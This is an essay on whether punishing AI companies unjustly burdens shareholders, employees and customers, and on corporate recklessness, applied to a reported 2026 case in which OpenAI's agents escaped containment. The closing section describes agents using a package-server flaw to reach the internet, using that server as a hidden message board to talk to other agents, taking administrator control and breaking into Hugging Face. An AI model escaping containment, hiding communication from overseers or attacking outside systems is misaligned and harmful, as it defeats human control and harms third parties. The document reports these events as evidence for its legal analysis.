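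A punished company's extra losses don't necessarily benefit the victim. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay its rival Pennzoil $10.5 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages, for interfering with Pennzoil's deal to buy part of Getty Oil. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and settled for $3 billion. Using both companies' share prices, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (1988) found that Pennzoil's shareholders gained only about 17 cents during the dispute for each dollar that Texaco's shareholders lost. This was one unusually bitter case, but it suggests that penalties big enough to threaten a company's survival can cost its shareholders much more than the victim gains.

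The extra loss seems to depend on who was hurt. Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that US authorities had pursued for false accounting. They estimated that the companies lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from all the legal penalties, because investors and trading partners no longer trusted them. Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly found that when companies broke environmental laws, their market value fell by only about the amount of the legal penalties. Pollution mostly hurts people who do no business with the company and so have none to withdraw. The attack on Hugging Face also hurt an outsider, so a penalty for it might cost OpenAI's owners roughly its face value. But OpenAI sells agents to businesses that give them access to their own systems, and those customers might well care that its agents had escaped.

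Whether managers escape the consequences is more disputed. H. Lee Sarokin, a retired federal judge, complained that innocent shareholders pay punitive damages while executives, who have often left by then, keep their salaries and bonuses. The law firm Horvitz & Levy summarized his essay in *Should Corporations Be Immune from Punitive Damages?* (2009). Sarokin based his opinion on experience, but the best-known study of managers found something very different.

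In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin traced 2,206 people whom US authorities had held responsible for false accounting in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of them had been fired. Many lost money on their own shares, paid fines, or could no longer work in similar posts. Prosecutors charged 28% with crimes, and the prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more.

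That is strong evidence against the idea that managers always escape the consequences, but it may not apply to AI companies. The study covered only managers the authorities had named, so it can't show how many guilty managers were never named. Some of those in the sample would have left anyway during proceedings that lasted for years. Most importantly, false accounting deceives shareholders, which gives them a strong reason to want the culprits gone. A dangerous test may serve shareholders' interests, since a company that tests quickly can release its model sooner, and the risk falls mainly on other people. If such tests usually cause no harm, a board may see a manager whose test did cause harm as unlucky and keep her.

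Ordinary employees also fare badly after a scandal. In *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees*, Jung Ho Choi and Brandon Gipper (2024) combined US census records with cases of serious false accounting. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, employees of the guilty companies lost a total of about half a year's wages and were much more likely to leave their jobs after the fraud, though most of them presumably had nothing to do with the accounts.

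Penalties only partly explain why those workers fared so badly. The companies had hired too many people while their false accounts made them look successful, and had to shrink once the truth came out. An AI company punished for a reckless test hasn't necessarily hired anyone it can't afford, so its staff could do much better. But they would be in a similar position if investors had valued the company on the assumption that its testing was safe, and stopped funding it when they found out otherwise.

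## Is it unjust that shareholders, employees and customers pay?

If a jury orders an AI company to pay for a reckless test, most of the loss falls on people who had nothing to do with the test. John Hasnas thinks this is reason enough not to punish companies at all. In *Reflections on Corporate Moral Responsibility and the Problem Solving Technique of Alexander the Great* (2012), he proposed that we stop arguing about whether a company can be guilty and ask what would change if it could.

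### Hasnas's argument

His argument has seven steps:

1. To punish people is to harm them because they did wrong. If they did nothing wrong, harming them is mere coercion.
2. A company cannot feel harm, so any harm aimed at it passes through to human beings.
3. Those human beings are mostly customers, employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.
4. Punishing a company therefore means harming innocent people for what others did, which is collective punishment.
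5. Collective punishment is unjust even when it deters, because it uses innocent people as a means to other people's ends.
6. The only practical difference that a company's moral responsibility makes is that it permits us to punish the company.
7. So we may call companies responsible only if we don't treat this as permission to punish them.

Hasnas argues that moral responsibility makes no other practical difference, because people can hold a company liable, regulate it and condemn it without deciding whether it is guilty. They can make it pay for harm that its employees cause because a duty to repay doesn't depend on guilt, just as someone who innocently receives stolen goods still has to return them. The public can condemn it because "BP was reckless" is convenient shorthand for a statement about people who worked there and are hard to identify. Hasnas (2019) used a similar list to answer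 Pettit's worry that people could escape responsibility by forming a company. He argued that lawsuits, regulators' fines and a damaged reputation would still cost them enough.

His main example of harm to the innocent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light in 2001. Andersen survived when the partner in charge of the Enron work pleaded guilty to obstructing justice, but collapsed when prosecutors charged the firm itself with the same offence. About 85,000 people in 390 offices lost their jobs. Many soon moved to rival firms, so that figure overstates the lasting damage, but almost none of them had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction.

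Prosecutors never charged Enron. Hasnas thinks the reason is obvious, since Enron's shareholders were the main victims of the fraud and a fine would have taken even more from them. Enron is a poor guide to AI companies, however, because its executives deceived the shareholders, whereas a developer that skips precautions to release its model sooner may make its shareholders richer.

Hasnas accepts that punishing companies deters wrongdoing. He says that threatening to punish parents for their teenagers' crimes would also deter, but we don't do it because it would be unjust.

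Hasnas objects to criminal punishment but not to punitive damages, because he thinks courts award them to give companies a reason to prevent dangerous behaviour, and that they need not imply moral blame. This is close to Weil's view but differs from existing law, which requires malice or recklessness. It also makes it harder for him to claim that criminal fines use innocent people merely as a means. A shareholder who loses $10,000 to a punitive award is as badly off as one who loses $10,000 to a criminal fine, and in both cases the court takes the money partly to influence how other people behave. If the fine uses her merely as a means, the award seems to as well. Hasnas must either object to large punitive awards too or say that the condemnation is what makes fines unjust, not the loss. Someone who defends punitive damages as deserved can't use his exemption, because he grants it only to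 awards that aren't really punishment.

Judge Sarokin objects that corporate fines let guilty executives escape and make shareholders pay. He wrote on HuffPost that people, not corporations, commit crimes, and that many of the shareholders who pay a fine may not have owned their shares when the wrong occurred. According to Horvitz & Levy, he would make executives pay punitive damages instead of their companies. In 1998 the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell also doubted that awards against companies punish the people who are to blame. Sarokin's objection would be met if the guilty executives bore the whole penalty. Hasnas would still object on behalf of the shareholders if the executives went to prison and the company paid as well.

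### Taxpayers and pension savers in court

The US Supreme Court has taken the same thought seriously, at least for cities. In *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), concert promoters had sued Newport, Rhode Island, for violating their right to free speech by cancelling their licence. A jury awarded $200,000 in punitive damages against the city, but the Court held that cities are immune from such damages under the federal civil rights law the promoters had used. The majority reasoned that the award would punish only taxpayers, through higher taxes or worse services, and give a windfall to a plaintiff who had already been fully compensated. It saw no justice in making "blameless or unknowing taxpayers" pay.

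The justices relied on a long line of older cases. In 1846, for example, the Supreme Court of Louisiana considered a claim against the city of Lafayette, whose officials had ordered the demolition of a woman's house in defiance of a court order. The judges agreed that the city had to compensate her but refused to add punitive damages, because the money would come from "widows, orphans, aged men and women, and strangers". Like Hasnas, they thought innocent people could fairly share the cost of compensation but not of punishment.

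The decision doesn't protect companies, and one of the cases it cites distinguished companies from cities. In 1877 Missouri's highest court said that citizens don't stand in quite the same relation to city officials as stockholders do to a company's agents, and that there was more reason to hold private companies liable for their agents' malice. Stockholders can sell their shares and may receive dividends from a company's misconduct, but a resident of Newport can't sell her stake in the city without selling her house, and she receives no dividends from its officials' misconduct.

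Three justices dissented in the Newport case, mainly on procedural grounds. One of them, William Brennan, added that when elected representatives adopt an unconstitutional policy, it is "perfectly reasonable" to make the citizens pay, because they are ultimately responsible for it. The majority conceded that taxpayers might, in some extreme case, be directly responsible for an abuse. Both sides assumed that whether the payers were innocent depended on their part in the wrong, which matters a great deal for a company controlled by its founder.

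The best-known judicial passage on who ultimately pays a company's punitive damages is by Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, in *Zazu Designs v. L'Oreal* (1992). L'Oreal had sold hair colouring under the name Zazu, which a salon already used. The trial judge awarded the salon $1 million in punitive damages, 5% of what he believed L'Oreal to be worth. Easterbrook overturned the whole judgment, including the award. He called the wealth of a corporation "an illusion", because investors own everything a company has and pay any punitive award through the value of their shares. Those investors may be of average means, he wrote, and many save through pension trusts and mutual funds. *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, an article about basing awards on wealth, also concludes that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence and an improper basis for retribution.

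Easterbrook took it for granted that investors would pay, and did not call this unjust. He objected to setting the amount by the size of the company. He pointed out that General Motors sells more defective cars than Chrysler, so it already pays more in ordinary damages without any extra charge for being large. His objection applies to jurors who keep raising an award until it seems large enough to hurt a huge company. An award of 5% of Anthropic's value would be about $55 billion. Weil's formula avoids this objection because it depends on the size of the risk, although the same investors would still pay.

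### Three ways to harm someone innocent

Hasnas describes all criminal punishment of companies as collective punishment, but innocent people can suffer from a group's punishment in different ways. Toni Erskine (2010), in *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls*, separated three of them when she discussed the punishment of states. Applied to an AI company, they look like this:

- Guilt by association means treating people as guilty because they belong to a group that did wrong. An example would be a university that refuses to hire an engineer because her old employer ran a reckless test, although she worked on something else.
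- Harm aimed at the wrong party means deliberately making some people suffer for what others did. An example would be a court that seized shareholders' savings because the executives had fled abroad.
- Overspill is the harm that a penalty does to bystanders when the target is the guilty party. An example would be a recruiter who loses her job after an award forces the company to cancel a training run.

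Hasnas compares corporate punishment to the Hollywood blacklist, which was guilt by association, and to punishing parents for their children's crimes, which would aim harm at the wrong party. He needs such comparisons because harm that merely spills over onto others seldom makes a punishment unjust. *Skepticism About Corporate Punishment Revisited* (Sarch 2019) reports that the legal scholar Glanville Williams took a similar view of fines, which he thought were really aimed at shareholders.

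If a company can't be guilty, Williams and Hasnas are right, because the penalty can only be aimed at the people who bear it. But if a company can be guilty, the penalty can be aimed at the company, and its shareholders can be bystanders. Schwenkenbecher (2011), in *How to Punish Collective Agents*, a response to Erskine, treats a state's duty to fight world poverty as a collective duty that doesn't attach to any individual. If an AI company's duty to test safely is also collective in this way, a shareholder hasn't broken it when the company does. Hasnas's charge of collective punishment therefore depends on whether companies can be guilty, a question he hoped to avoid.

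### Five people who might pay

The replies to Hasnas work for some of the people who pay and fail for others. Suppose that a listed AI company is worth $500 billion and that its shareholders bear the whole of a penalty. Here is what five people or bodies would lose from an award of $1 billion, and from one of $81 billion, the price of the gamble in Weil's example:

| Who | What they have at stake | Loss from $1 billion | Loss from $81 billion |
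|---|---|---|---|
| Early employee | $5 million in shares | $10,000 | $810,000 |
| Pension saver | $500 of shares, through an index fund | $1 | $81 |
| Founder | $20 billion in shares and most of the votes | $40 million | $3.24 billion |
| Charity | $100 billion in shares | $200 million | $16.2 billion |
| Paying user | A subscription of $20 a month | Nothing | Nothing directly, but the service might close |

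An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so the saver may not know she owns shares in this company. The employee could also lose her job if the company ran short of money.

### Prison harms families too

Almost every punishment hurts people close to the target, and so do most lawsuits and regulations. Jailing a burglar can leave his children without a home, but few people think courts should let burglars go. Sarch thinks this is a plausible answer to the spillover problem. On this view, the harm to shareholders is acceptable if the penalty's benefits clearly outweigh it.

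Hasnas replies that courts regret the harm to a prisoner's children and try to keep it small, but they want shareholders to lose money. Without that loss, he argues, a fine would give the company no reason to police its staff.

Whether courts intend shareholders to lose money depends on why they are punishing the company. Suppose that a rich admirer of the company repaid every shareholder after the verdict, but the company still had to cancel its next training run. That would satisfy a judge who wanted the company to suffer the setback it deserved, but not one who had hoped that angry shareholders would demand safer tests. So the shareholders' loss is a side effect if the aim is to give the company what it deserves, and a means if the aim is to deter through shareholders. Hasnas's objection that punishment uses innocent people therefore fits the deterrent awards he accepts better than the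 deserved punishment he condemns.

He could still object that the proportions differ, since a burglar normally suffers more from his punishment than his children do. In the earlier illustration of a $1 billion penalty, the decision-makers bore at most 15% of the loss, and few would defend a prison system in which families bore 85% of the suffering. A collectivist can answer that the company, the real offender, bears the entire setback. That is correct if companies can deserve setbacks, but the human losses are just as large, and Sarch's test requires the benefits to outweigh them.

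The comparison with families works well for the saver and the user. A loss of $1 is like the loss to the shopkeeper who used to sell the burglar cigarettes, and no court takes such losses into account. If the employee loses her job, she is more like one of the children. Sarch suggests that the state might owe support to prisoners' dependants, and by the same reasoning it might owe help to staff who lose their jobs because of a penalty. The charity is hard to classify because it could absorb a loss of $200 million, but a loss of $16.2 billion might end grants to people who had even less influence over the test than the employee did. The comparison does not apply to the founder, who is like the burglar if he ordered the test and like a negligent accomplice if he should have stopped it.

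### Shareholders chose the risk and profit from it

Nobody has to own shares in an AI company. Shareholders can make a great deal of money when its gambles succeed, and limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested. Choice, profit and limited liability support different conclusions, though defenders of corporate fines sometimes treat them as a single argument.

Hasnas denies that choice makes the penalty fair. Black diners in the segregated South knew they faced criminal punishment for sitting in the white section of a restaurant, and they could have eaten at home, but the law still wronged them. Hasnas is right that knowing about an unjust condition isn't the same as consenting to it, but the analogy assumes that the rule making shareholders pay is unjust, which is the point in dispute. Unlike the diners, an investor who dislikes the rule also has comparable alternatives,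 such as government bonds or shares in a more cautious company, and if she accepts the risk, she gets a lower share price in exchange.

Founders chose to take on the company's risks. So did early employees, who could have worked elsewhere and probably knew more about the company's testing than any outside investor. People saving through an index fund had little choice, since their employer may have picked the fund, and the fund has to buy whatever is in its index. A charity may own shares because of a restructuring, as the OpenAI Foundation does, and the people it helps made no such choice. Customers chose the product, but few people who pay $20 for a chatbot think they are agreeing to cover part of its maker's legal bills.

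Hasnas says justice requires shareholders only to give back what they gained from the wrong. Someone who innocently receives stolen goods has to return them, but doesn't deserve to go to jail for theft. He is right that profiting from a wrong doesn't prove guilt. But he seems to overlook that shareholders also gain from a dangerous test because limited liability shifts the worst of the risk to strangers.

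Suppose the company is worth $500 billion and runs a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. If the disaster happened, the shareholders would lose their $500 billion and the victims would bear the other $1.5 trillion. The test therefore imposes an uncompensated expected cost of $1.5 billion on other people. If an insurer could have covered that $1.5 trillion, the shareholders would have paid a premium of at least $1.5 billion, and no one would have called it collective punishment.

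This is the best answer to Hasnas, but it justifies a charge and not a punishment. It treats shareholders as people who got something without paying for it, whether or not they or the company deserve to suffer. It also limits who should pay, since only people who owned shares when the company ran the test benefited from the unpaid risk. Sarokin's late arrival bought hers afterwards, although she got a discount if the market already expected the penalty.

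The argument from unpaid risk applies fully to the founder and the early employee, whose shares may have grown enormously because the company moved fast. It also applies to the saver, but she is one of the strangers who would bear the disaster, and a disaster would also damage the other companies her pension is invested in. She might gladly give up $81 for a system of charges that made such tests rarer. The charity profited like any other owner, so it can't object to paying its part, even though its beneficiaries may suffer. The user has no profits to give back. If every developer had to pay for its risks and raised its prices as a result, she would be paying the full cost of what she uses. It would be unfair to make her pay for a test that a company ran before she became a customer, but one company can seldom raise its prices to recover an old penalty.

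John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, goes further and doubts that shareholders are so innocent, a term he calls "overused" in *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee 2022). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Behind the Corporate Curtain Shareholders Not So Innocent* gives his reason. Lawyers have assumed since the 1930s that shareholders are too scattered to control managers, and Coffee questions whether that is still true. His doubt is justified about a founder with most of the votes, who resembles Brennan's citizens more than Newport's unknowing taxpayers. A charity that appoints the directors, as OpenAI's does, is in much the same position, since its trustees could have insisted on safer tests. The argument doesn't apply to the saver, whose fund manager votes for her, and barely applies to an employee whose shares carry a tiny fraction of the votes.

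### Losing money without being blamed

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that punishment differs from other penalties, such as parking tickets, because it expresses resentment and disapproval. If he was right, a court that condemns a company does not punish its shareholders, even if their shares fall from $500 to $499 as a result, because it is not condemning them.

Sarch makes a similar point with a company of four people, only one of whom is innocent. Convicting the company isn't the same as convicting each of them, because a company also consists of its procedures, priorities and ways of making decisions, and these can show disregard for others. The court must still decide how to distribute the penalty, and it may be able to spare the innocent person.

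In theory, this answers the charge of guilt by association fairly well. The saver's and the user's reputations are safe, and nobody will think less of a charity's beneficiaries. The early employee's reputation is less secure. Strudler worries that "the company was reckless" seems to cover the accountants, and the worry has some basis in ordinary life, since a former colleague or a neighbour may not ask which team she worked on. The founder may suffer most, because people easily confuse a famous founder with his company, though he has little to complain about if he approved the test.

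But a loss still has to be fair even when it carries no blame. The secretaries at Arthur Andersen lost their jobs whether or not anyone blamed them. If the saver's loss is more like a tax than a fine, we can still ask whether the tax is reasonable. In the Newport case, the justices thought it fair for taxpayers to share the cost of compensating a victim, but they objected to making taxpayers pay more than that because the victim had already been fully compensated.

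Weil's scheme invites the same objection. After OpenAI had paid for Hugging Face's rebuilt servers, Hugging Face could still collect billions of dollars for a danger to the whole public. The scheme would be easier to defend if most of the money went to the public. Some US states already take a share of punitive awards, and Indiana takes 75%. Under such a rule, the saver and the user would get something back as citizens, and the charity's beneficiaries might too, depending on how the state spent the money. But the early employee would recover very little of her $810,000.

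### Making the innocent pay less

Courts could also shield at least some innocent people from a penalty. Coffee thinks they have to if they want penalties to work. He writes on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that large companies absorb today's fines as a cost of doing business, but a much bigger fine might bankrupt them or lead to mass layoffs, and few judges would risk that. He wants to reduce the burden on employees, creditors and others so that courts can use stronger penalties, whereas Hasnas wants to protect the same people by giving up corporate punishment.

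Coffee reports that corporate fines, even record ones, seldom move a company's share price. Most savers therefore lose almost nothing from them at present, and Arthur Andersen is an unusual case. But a fine that investors don't notice is unlikely to hinder the company either. Punishment starts to do serious harm to innocent people at about the same level of severity at which it starts to hinder the company.

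Coffee's best-known remedy, which he proposed in 1981, is the equity fine. The company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash, and the state or a victims' fund can keep or sell them. Suppose the $500 billion company has a billion shares worth $500 each and owes $81 billion. It could issue about 193 million new shares, and every share would then be worth about $419. The old shareholders would lose the same amount as they would from a cash penalty, but the company would keep its cash and wouldn't need to dismiss staff, default on its debts or close its service.

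An equity fine would fully protect the user and save the employee's job, though not her shares. It would do nothing for the saver or the charity. The founder could lose some control as well as money if the new shares carried votes. But the company could still start its next training run, so the fine would hardly punish it if punishment has to set back the company's own plans. And because the fine would fall only on shareholders, it would be harder to call their losses overspill. Coffee's equity fine works better as a way to charge the owners for a risk than to punish the company.

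Court orders might affect the company more than fines do, and its owners less. Sarch mentions community service and probation, in which a company has to meet conditions that a court sets. A judge could forbid an AI company to run hacking tests for a year unless outside monitors were present. Hasnas would say that such an order punishes only by reducing profits, so the shareholders still pay. That seems wrong about companies whose staff also want to be the first to build something. The order could frustrate the people who plan those tests every day they work, while a saver who owns some of the company's shares would probably never hear of it.

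Sarch also cites Will Thomas's proposal that the company pay the fine and then recover the money from the managers who were to blame. If the guilty manager were the founder with $20 billion, he could repay a $1 billion award in full, and the employee, the saver and the charity would lose nothing. He could not repay $81 billion, and only a few of the world's richest people, such as Elon Musk, could. For most AI companies, an award on that scale would fall mainly on people who did nothing wrong, whatever form it took.

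## Can a company be reckless when little harm followed?

The loss that shareholders and staff should bear depends partly on how badly their company behaved. Recklessness, the usual minimum for punitive damages, doesn't require that harm occurred. A plaintiff has to show that the company knew of the risk, that the risk was substantial, and that the company had no good enough reason to take it. All three are harder to prove about an organization than about a driver who speeds past a school.

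### A shot that breaks a pair of glasses

A tort plaintiff needs some harm to sue, but the harm can be tiny. In 1991 West Virginia's highest court imagined a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The court thought a jury could reasonably award $10 for the glasses and thousands of dollars in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court quoted the example in 1993, when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages against TXO, an oil and gas company that had made a bogus claim about who owned some gas rights. The victims had spent $19,000 on lawyers to defeat the claim. Three justices reasoned that the scheme could have cost the victims millions if it had worked.

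Weil's awards for near misses extend this idea from TXO, which wanted the larger harm, to companies like OpenAI, which nobody suggests wanted a catastrophe.

Retributivists disagree about whether the outcome of a risky choice affects how much punishment is deserved. In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that people deserve punishment for choosing to impose a risk without sufficient reason, and that the outcome doesn't change how much they deserve. A drunk driver who gets home safely has made the same choice as one who kills a child. On this view, OpenAI deserves the same punishment for the July test whether its agents stole test answers or shut down a hospital's computers, provided it knew the same things beforehand.

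The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks a reckless driver who kills someone deserves more punishment than an equally reckless driver who doesn't, because he has done a further wrong. Moore adds that we would think him cold if he felt no worse than the other driver. He also argues that if luck in outcomes couldn't affect desert, luck in character and circumstances couldn't either, and then nobody would deserve anything. On his view, OpenAI would deserve punishment mainly for what happened to Hugging Face and less for the danger it created.

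Many US states make it a crime to endanger others recklessly even if nobody gets hurt, but they punish it far less than a reckless killing. This mostly fits Alexander and Ferzan's view that recklessness can deserve punishment without harm, and Moore's view that harm increases the punishment deserved. So a company can be reckless even when little harm follows, but it is harder to determine whether a particular company was reckless.

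### Whose awareness counts?

In a company of several thousand people, some will know about a danger and others won't. Legal systems differ on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

US federal criminal law has the widest rule for corporate guilt. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad's secret rebates, a company has been guilty if any employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This holds even if the company forbade the conduct. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction for a purchasing agent's threats to a supplier, which the agent had made against the company's explicit instructions.

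Under the traditional UK rule, a company is at fault only if the people at the top, its "directing mind", are at fault. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1971, after a Tesco supermarket ran out of washing powder it had advertised at a low price and charged a customer the full price. The store manager hadn't checked the shelves, but the Lords held that his failure wasn't Tesco's. The rule makes small firms easier to convict than large ones, whose heads rarely know what happens in each store. In 2023 Parliament widened it for economic crimes such as fraud, so that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within their authority. The government has since moved to extend the change to all crimes.

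Federal prosecutors have also won convictions without finding a guilty person of any rank. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, Bownes (1987) upheld a verdict against a Boston bank that had failed to report cash withdrawals. Banks have to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with a single bundle of cash worth more than that. The bank filed no reports until a grand jury subpoenaed it. At trial, McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted on 31 counts.

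The trial judge had told the jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies "compartmentalize knowledge". *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on blame for harm done by AI, quotes that passage with approval. The bank is a real example of the problem raised by the imaginary board, whose minutes recorded a danger that no single director believed in.

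Knowledge alone wasn't enough to convict the bank, which also had to have broken the law willfully. Jurors can't find willfulness by adding up the states of mind of people who each meant no harm. LexPlug's summary of the case, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, gives "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law as one way to prove it. Other courts are wary of even combining employees' knowledge. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a fraud verdict against the government contractor SAIC because the trial judge had let jurors find guilty knowledge by combining pieces of information that were innocent on their own.

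Australia's federal Criminal Code lets prosecutors look at a company's culture. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, an official guide for lawyers, sets out four ways to show that a company authorized or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can show that the board was reckless, or that a senior manager was, although in the second case the company can defend itself by proving that it took proper care. They can also show that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain one that required people to obey the law. Culture includes any "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice", so an unwritten understanding can outweigh the official handbook.

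Lawyers dispute whether such a company can be reckless if none of its staff was. Eric Colvin, a law professor, thinks it can, because the fault may lie in the company's culture alone. The Attorney-General's Department reads Australian law as requiring at least one reckless person. It gives the example of a construction company that lets its safety standards slide until a crane driver kills a colleague. If a bad culture could supply any state of mind, it argues, nothing would separate the company's manslaughter from murder. A company can be negligent even if no employee was, however, because a court may combine the conduct of any number of employees (Attorney-General's Department, *12.4 Negligence*).

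Elise Bant, a law professor in Western Australia, argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* that a company's state of mind shows in its systems and policies, so there is no need to search for an individual in the company who had it. If a bank keeps using software that charges customers after they have died, the system shows what the bank is prepared to do, whoever wrote the code. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies her theory to AI developers and concludes that a developer with a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its products has a reckless state of mind.

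Lacking a safety process doesn't seem enough to show that a developer was aware of the danger, because it may never have thought about it. That failure is negligence, and often gross negligence. Bant's approach is more convincing when the system itself shows that the company had noticed the risk. If alarms go off regularly and the standard procedure is to log them and carry on, it's hard to claim that the company was unaware.

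These rules apply to crimes. US states are divided on when a company owes punitive damages in civil suits. Some make a company pay for any employee's recklessness on the job. Many others, including California and New York, require that management authorized or approved the act or was itself reckless. In California, that authorization, approval or recklessness must come from an officer, a director or a "managing agent", which the state's supreme court defined in 1999 as an employee with substantial authority over decisions that set company policy. The plaintiff also needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. In 2008, the US Supreme Court split four to four on which approach to use in maritime law, in a case about the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran onto a reef after its captain, who had been drinking, left the bridge.

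A retributivist should prefer the rule that requires management's involvement, since it stops courts from punishing a company for something its leaders neither wanted nor allowed. Its weakness is that a big company may divide knowledge among its managers as easily as among lower-level employees, such as bank tellers. A California appeals court faced this problem in 2002, in a case about a Ford Bronco rollover that killed three members of a family. The court let the jury combine what several managing agents knew. The US Supreme Court later sent the case back because of the size of the award.

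Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees an alert, realizes that a test is endangering outsiders, and lets it run to meet a deadline. The rules would treat her like this:

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Does hers make the company reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal criminal law | Any employee acting within the job and partly for the company | Yes |
| UK criminal law | People at the top and, for some crimes, senior managers | No |
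| Pooled knowledge | All employees together | The company knows what she knows, but a jury must still find indifference |
| Australia's Criminal Code | The board, senior managers, or any employee if the culture allowed the offence | Only if the culture allowed it |
| Punitive damages in California | Officers, directors and managing agents | Only if one of them authorized or approved it, or was reckless too |

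### What OpenAI knew in early July

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Ignoring a sign one has seen may be reckless, while missing it is at most negligent. California doesn't have to choose between the two because it isn't seeking punitive damages, but Hugging Face would have to if it sued for them.

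OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, contains some of the evidence. Most of it concerns Artifactory, a server that was supposed to supply the agents with software packages while keeping them off the internet.

- Around 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access, and noticed an agent using the server as a message board to communicate with other agents.
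- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and to the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the server, responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and spent two days closing the holes.
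- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. A day later, agents found a new way out.

The break-in at Hugging Face followed, between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But it says the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know in early July how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the wider implications for containment were not yet clear to the company.

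California says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it. But according to the technical report, OpenAI's own alarm on 19 July started an investigation, and staff contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding its credentials among the agents' files. On either account, the agents had by then been out of OpenAI's control for more than a week.

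If the law pools what different people at a company knew, the case that OpenAI was aware of the risk is fairly strong. In May, people at OpenAI knew that agents could reach the internet. In June, others knew that agents were using the server to move around the network. In July, responders knew of an administrator-level break-in on a server the agents used. By OpenAI's account, nobody in charge had all three facts, but anyone who did would have expected trouble from another round of hacking tests.

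Indifference is harder to show. The responders shut the server down, fixed the flaws they had found and warned its manufacturer within about a day, and a company that didn't care would have done less. The worst fact for OpenAI is that on 7 July, two days after discovering the break-in, it set agents to work on hacking tasks again in an environment that still depended on the same software. To prove that managers were reckless, a plaintiff would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had read. An executive who approved it believing that staff had fixed an ordinary software fault made a mistake, but one who had also seen the internal team's observations from May knowingly took a risk.

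Plaintiffs have found such evidence before. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because senior managers had received the results of failed crash tests and went ahead anyway. *Operational Agency* cites Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as the classic proof that a company knew of a risk. Nothing similar has come to light about the July test. The state alleges that, after the attack, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If so, that would help explain why the best evidence about July is still OpenAI's own account.

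OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control, but in judging recklessness, when it learned of each one matters more than the total. Escapes that staff had noticed before 7 July can show what the company knew that month, but any it discovered in September while searching old records can't. Now that OpenAI knows about all of them, they are all relevant to whether any future test is reckless.

California's two other main allegations, that OpenAI broke its own policies and that it had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", are in tension. A written rule about containment is good evidence that the company recognized the danger. But on Peter French's theory, an employee who breaks company policy isn't acting for the company, so the more plainly staff broke the rules, the less clear it is that the company acted. The allegation about culture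 would solve this problem if it were true, because the real policy would then be the unwritten one. A useful test from Australian courts is whether the employee reasonably expected that a senior manager would have approved. Here, that makes it important to know whether the staff on call on 27 June let the test run because they judged it harmless or because they thought nobody above them would welcome their stopping it.

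A growth-first culture is weak evidence of recklessness by itself, because almost every company wants to grow quickly. The allegation matters only if the hurry led people who saw a danger to disregard it.

OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour unexpected, and some lawyers doubt that the company can be held responsible for it. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". He is probably right about intent, which the federal hacking law requires, but recklessness requires only awareness of a risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that prosecutors do have statutes to use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Jack Nelson,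 a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and not locking its cage, though he wasn't sure the comparison fully fit the models.

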